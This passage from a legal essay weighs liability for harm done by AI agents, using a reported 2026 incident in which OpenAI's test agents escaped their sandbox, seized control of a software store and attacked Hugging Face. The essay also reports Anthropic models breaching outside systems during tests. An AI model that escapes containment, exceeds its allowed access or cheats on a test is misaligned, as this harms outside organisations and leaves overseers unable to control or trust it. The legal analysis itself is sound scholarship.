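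The Hugging Face attack is different because OpenAI built a sandbox to keep its agents in. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company that deliberately disables safeguards and leaves a network connection open could face liability under the recklessness provision. But recklessness in that provision concerns only the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers, and a badly guarded sandbox is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI did.

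The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation, because they involve deliberate human acts. Morris wrote his worm to enter strangers' machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a federal judge allowed a claim under the Act over a software update that had damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that as of August 2026 no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. In June 2026 the president ordered the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the order cannot change what prosecutors must prove.

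The Act also allows victims to sue, but it excludes civil claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face therefore could not sue OpenAI under the Act for training its models carelessly. It would have to show an intentional intrusion or sue under another law.

### Objective standards for the people behind the system

Ayres and Balkin propose judging the people who design, deploy and use an AI system by objective standards. The law could presume that these people intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or make them strictly liable. The presumption of intent is the riskiest of the three, because it resembles the rule from *DPP v Smith* that English law soon abandoned in murder cases. It is easier to defend when it leads to an award of damages rather than a prison sentence.

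Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove *actual malice*, meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs. A language model that invents a bribery scandal has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it this protection. They compare the model to a defective product instead of a reckless journalist, and would ask whether the companies involved had taken reasonable steps such as filtering its output. They would similarly give a defence to an AI company that had done enough to reduce copyright infringement, so courts would not have to compare every output with every original.

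The argument about fear is incomplete, because a developer can fear liability even if its model cannot. A developer that may have to pay for any careless falsehood about a senator could train its chatbot not to discuss senators. Users would then lose some of the open discussion that the actual malice rule protects. This is a reason to consider legitimate uses when setting the standard of care, but hardly a reason to keep a malice test that no chatbot's developer would ever fail.

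A bigger difficulty is that a standard of reasonable care could leave the victims of AI systems worse off than the victims of employees. Suppose a bank's telephone sales staff lie to 10 of every 10,000 customers, and each lie costs the customer $2,000. Under vicarious liability, the bank must normally pay those customers $20,000 in total, even if it trained and supervised its staff well. If the bank replaces the staff with AI agents that lie just as often, and it only has to show that it took reasonable care, it may owe nothing. The bank would then have a financial reason to switch to AI, even though its customers would be no safer.

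Ayres and Balkin could avoid this result by choosing strict liability, which is also an objective standard. But the comparison suggests that treating the AI system as an employee would be a more direct remedy.

### Treating the AI system as an employee

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for a human employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The bank would then owe its customers the same $20,000 as before. OpenAI would count as the employer of its test agents, since it ran them and wanted their results.

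Gervais and Nay reach a similar position through existing law. A business that authorises an employee to negotiate is usually bound by the deal, including terms it did not expect, and may be liable for lies the employee told to get it. American statutes on electronic commerce already recognise contracts that software makes without human review. The more discretion a business delegates, the more of the risk it generally bears. A company should therefore not be able to avoid a contract by arguing that its AI agent was too independent.

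An employer is not usually responsible, however, for something an employee does entirely for their own purposes, such as robbing a shop during a delivery round. OpenAI could argue that its agents had left their assigned work, because their instructions ruled out other methods and they knew that Hugging Face was off limits. Hugging Face could reply that the agents attacked it to do well in a test OpenAI had set, as a salesman might lie to reach a quota. That reply is reasonable, but the comparison is inexact because the salesman's lies bring in money for the employer, while the agents were undermining a measurement that OpenAI wanted to be accurate.

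A federal court can convict a company of an employee's crime only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. An AI system that cheats on OpenAI's own test probably doesn't mean to benefit OpenAI.

Some commentators on the July 2026 incident would go further and attribute the AI system's state of mind, as well as its conduct, to OpenAI. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI system had it, even if no human did. The law would in effect treat OpenAI as if the company itself had hacked Hugging Face. Supporters argue that this would put responsibility on the party best able to prevent the harm and encourage companies to invest in safeguards.

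Critics of treating an AI system "like an employee" compare the harm it does to a dog bite. The owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but convicting the owner of biting someone would be absurd. They add that if one junior employee did some unauthorised hacking, the employee would be charged and dismissed, but a prosecutor would probably not charge the company. With an AI system there is no human offender to take the blame, so treating it like an employee could be harsher on the company than the rule for actual employees.

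Attributing functional intent would also make a company's guilt depend on what its model believed. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, those models had been told they had no internet access, so they may have thought the real systems were part of the exercise. A court that judged the companies by their models' intent could convict OpenAI and acquit Anthropic, although both had failed to isolate their tests.

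If an agent's written admission that it lacked permission could convict its developer, the developer would have a strong reason to train its models not to write such admissions. Compensation only requires attributing the agent's conduct to the developer. The case for also attributing the agent's intent, in order to convict, is weak because it would condemn the developer for a guilty choice that no person made and could destroy some of the best evidence about dangerous models.

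### Recklessness in the decision to test or deploy

A prosecutor who cannot find a guilty mind at the moment of the harm can look for one earlier. Gervais and Nay would ask whether people at the company knew that a system might do serious harm and released it into a risky setting anyway. Those people need not have foreseen the exact harm. This approach judges people for choices they made, and it becomes easier to apply as evidence about AI agents accumulates. For example, a company that deploys an agent in 2026 has little reason to be surprised that it keeps trying when it meets an obstacle.

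The Hugging Face attack shows how such a case might begin. In September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges the following sequence:

- By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the shared software store to reach the internet.
- On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the store.
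- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised store offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents soon built a new message board.
- On 10 and 11 July, agents attacked Hugging Face.

If the people who restarted the tests on 7 July knew why the store had gone offline, a court could well find that they consciously disregarded a risk. If they thought they were repairing an ordinary fault, they may only have been negligent. California's Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Someone who ignores a sign has seen it and may be legally reckless, while someone who misses it is at most negligent.

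It is also hard to determine who in a large company was aware of what. An engineer may have seen the strange traffic, a security team may have closed the flaw, and a manager who knew about neither may have approved the next test. Some American courts treat a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even though no single employee may have known it all.

Like a negligence rule, a recklessness rule can discourage companies from investigating risks, and the doctrine of wilful blindness only partly corrects this. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their risk assessments, the containment they relied on and who approved each decision to reduce safeguards. Such a record can help show that a risk was justified, but it can also prove that the company knew about it.

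The risk must also be *unjustifiable*, and testing a model for dangerous abilities is valuable. A developer may have to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse in order to find out whether it could help criminals break into a power company. A jury should therefore judge the decision to run such a test separately from the decision to run it in a sandbox that has already failed.

Legislators could make it easier to prosecute reckless decisions by creating an offence like the *Model Penal Code*'s reckless endangerment, which covers only risks of death or serious injury. Gervais and Nay favour narrow offences of this kind for high-risk uses of AI, but warn that broad ones could discourage useful work. They would still treat criminal law as a last resort. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, such as the one Slabe proposes, prosecutors would not have to prove awareness of the risk, because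 the company would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

### Wild animals and tame ones

Courts have long dealt with harm done by animals, which act on their own but cannot be guilty. The common law makes the keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger or an elephant, strictly liable if it hurts someone. For a tame animal, such as a dog or a horse, strict liability applies only if the keeper knew or had reason to know that this particular animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. A keeper who did not know may still be liable for negligence.

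The English case of *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) shows how little an animal's intentions matter. A small dog ran barking at a circus elephant, which chased it and knocked down a booth, injuring a performer inside. The elephant was well trained, and the judge, Patrick Devlin, accepted that it was normally no more dangerous than a cow. He held the circus liable anyway, because the law classifies all elephants as wild, however tame a particular one may be. He added that if someone woke to find an escaped tiger on the bed and had a heart attack, the tiger's friendly intentions would be irrelevant.

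Under the rule for tame animals, courts consider an animal's temperament only to decide whether its keeper had a warning. If a dog has snapped at visitors every week, its owner knows enough to lock it up, and no court has to decide whether the dog is malicious. It makes sense to consider an AI model's intent for a similar reason, to predict what the model will do. A developer that knows its chatbot has repeatedly deceived users should bear the risk of keeping it in service.

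For AI, the first problem is to decide which systems count as wild. People have known for thousands of years that tigers are dangerous and sheep mostly are not, but the same general-purpose model can summarise emails or attack a server, depending on its tools and instructions. Legislators could classify systems by capability and treat a model that can break into well-defended computers as wild. The result would resemble Weil's strict liability for frontier AI.

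The rule for tame animals is more flexible, but a dog remains the same dog after it bites someone, whereas a developer may retrain a model, change its name and run ten thousand copies. If an earlier version escaped from a sandbox, it is unclear whether the developer has been warned about the new one. The warning should apply until tests show that the tendency has gone, just as sending a vicious dog to obedience school does not by itself give its keeper a fresh start.

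Whether OpenAI had been warned also depends on when it learned of earlier incidents. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state also alleges that OpenAI and others identified several of the intrusions only after the Hugging Face attack. An earlier intrusion discovered after the attack shows that the agents were already dangerous, but not that OpenAI knew it at the time.

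### The standards applied to the Hugging Face attack

The table applies each standard to the July 2026 attack. The same conduct can look like a crime, an accident or a harm that someone must compensate, depending on whose mind or behaviour the court examines.

| Standard | What somebody must prove | About whom | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access to Hugging Face's computers without authorisation | People at OpenAI | They meant the agents to stay in the sandbox |
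| Reasonable care | A reasonable developer would have contained or monitored the agents better, and that would have prevented the attack | OpenAI | Few settled standards exist for containing agents, and negligence law often excludes purely financial loss |
| Attributed conduct | The agents did something that would make an employer liable if an employee did it | The agents, then their connection to OpenAI | The agents broke their instructions and undermined OpenAI's test |
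| Attributed conduct and intent | The agents also meant to enter and knew they lacked permission | The agents | A conviction would require new law, and no person made the guilty choice |
| Recklessness | Someone knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that agents would attack outsiders, and went ahead | The people who approved or resumed the tests | They may have missed the signs |
| Wild animal | The agents are of a dangerous kind and caused the harm | The agents as a class | The rule mainly covers physical harm, and courts have applied it to animals |
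| Tame animal | OpenAI knew that these agents tended to break out | OpenAI | OpenAI may have discovered many of the earlier escapes only later |

The strongest evidence is about the agents' own minds, but it matters mainly in the two rows on attribution. For OpenAI, the evidence of negligence seems stronger than the evidence of recklessness. The company resumed testing two days after taking a compromised system offline, and it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. Showing what the people in charge believed when they restarted the tests would require internal documents.

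### The California lawsuits

LASST's suit, the most direct attempt to close the gap, relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids anyone to access a computer "knowingly and without permission" or to cause someone else to do so. LASST alleges that the agents knew what they were doing and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It bases the second allegation partly on OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

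Both allegations face difficulties. The first works only if a court attributes the agents' knowledge to the company. The second requires evidence that someone at OpenAI believed an intrusion was probable and avoided finding out. Giving agents impossible tasks makes them more likely to cheat, but that does not mean anyone expected them to cheat by attacking a company, let alone a particular one.

LASST also has to show that it has a right to sue, because the agents attacked Hugging Face and not LASST. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue if they have lost money or property because of an unlawful business practice. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's claimed injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the incident. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious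 plaintiff, had not acted. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. Part of the order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, whether directly or through AI agents. If the problem is that nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, this wording wouldn't fix it, because OpenAI could say it didn't know about the next escape either. An order to monitor tests continuously, or to stop them after the first sign of an escape, would be more useful.

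LASST also relies on AB 316, a California statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. In a case over harm by AI, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". For example, if a delivery company's AI agent cancelled a pharmacy's order and a patient went without insulin, the company could not argue that the agent's independent decision broke the link between the company's conduct and the injury.

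AB 316 removes the defence that an AI agent acted by itself, but it does not create a new kind of liability. A claimant must still prove everything the relevant law requires, so a claim that depends on knowledge fails if nobody with the relevant knowledge can be found. Defendants can also still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that other people share the blame. A company could therefore bring back much of the excluded argument by saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

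California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, tried to answer that argument in advance when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards during experiments, had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and broke its own internal policies.

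The state alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards, whereas LASST alleges that it "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's computers. The state could prove its claim from the company's own decisions and documents, without any finding about the agents' intentions.

The choice of laws makes this possible. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a community's safety or comfort, and of misleading the public about its testing in breach of the Unfair Competition Law. California courts have applied nuisance law to products before. An appeal court held lead paint manufacturers liable for promoting the paint for use in homes when they knew it was hazardous there, whether or not they intended to poison any child. That case helps the state on intent, but a court may doubt that a series of computer intrusions is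 a nuisance in the same sense as lead paint in homes.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the total would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, but it could be enormous if each misleading statement to each customer counted.

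OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour. He added that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This reply helps OpenAI on the standard of care, because if every careful laboratory has the same problem, that is some evidence that reasonable care does not prevent it. But it also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, since every laboratory had identified it.

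Other states are investigating on similar grounds. MLex (2026) reports that Alabama and 14 other states with Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI in August to preserve documents, saying the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. These laws are attractive to officials because they can often enforce them without proving that anyone intended to hack a computer.

### Florida's lawsuit

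Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, shootings and other harm. According to PPC Land (2026), its ten claims include negligence, gross negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, and strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn.

The claims cover much of the range of legal standards, and the same evidence can support several of them. For example, Florida alleges that OpenAI cut the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model from months to about a week to release it a day before a Google announcement. A jury might decide that a reasonable company would have taken longer, which would support negligence. If safety staff asked for more time and managers overruled them, as Florida also alleges, the conduct looks more like gross negligence. The design claim depends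 less on the haste than on whether a safer chatbot was available. To prove fraud, the state must show that OpenAI knew its assurances about safety were false, or did not care whether they were true.

None of these claims requires the court to decide what ChatGPT intended. But suing Altman personally raises the question of what he knew and did, since a chief executive is not responsible for every fault of a company. The Attorney General has also expanded Florida's wider investigation to consider possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

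In September a federal judge sent the lawsuit back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Two weeks later Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside safeguards, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would restrict OpenAI long before a jury decided whether it had been careless.

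### Dividing fault among developer, deployer and user

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in July 2026, so it could not blame another company for what was done in either role. Usually the developer and deployer are different parties, and a third, the user, tells the model what to do.

Each party should answer for the precautions it controlled. The developer can test whether a model tends to deceive people and warn its customers if it does. The deployer decides which systems the model can access and whether a person must approve its actions. The user controls the instructions and takes most of the blame for requesting something criminal. A hospital that lets a chatbot change prescriptions cannot reasonably expect the developer to have planned for that ward, but it can't be expected to discover a fault that the developer knew about and concealed.

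AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from citing its autonomy as an excuse, but they can still blame one another. Suppose a contractor rents an AI-controlled crane that drops a beam on a passer-by. The jury finds the developer 30% at fault for a weakness it should have caught, the rental company 50% for disabling an alarm, and the contractor 20% for ignoring a warning light. It awards the passer-by $800,000 for medical costs and lost wages and $200,000 for pain, but the contractor is bankrupt.

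In California, a court can make each careless party pay all of the financial loss, but only its own share of the award for pain.

| | Financial loss | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer's share of fault (30%) | $240,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Rental company's share of fault (50%) | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Contractor's share of fault (20%) | $160,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
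| What the passer-by can recover | $800,000 | $160,000 | $960,000 |

The developer and the rental company must together cover the contractor's $160,000 share of the financial loss, while the passer-by loses the $40,000. If the law also assigned a share of fault to the AI system, the passer-by could lose that share of the award for pain as well, because the system has no money. Not assigning fault to the AI system therefore protects victims, whatever jurors think the system intended.

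Companies can rearrange these shares by contract. A developer may require the businesses that use its model to reimburse it for any damages it owes, and a large developer can often impose such terms on a small customer. Those terms determine who ultimately bears the loss, but they do not bind the passer-by, who never agreed to them. They can also shift the loss away from the company that could have prevented the harm. If the rental company has promised to cover the developer's mistakes as well as its own, the developer has less reason to fix a weakness that no one else can fix.
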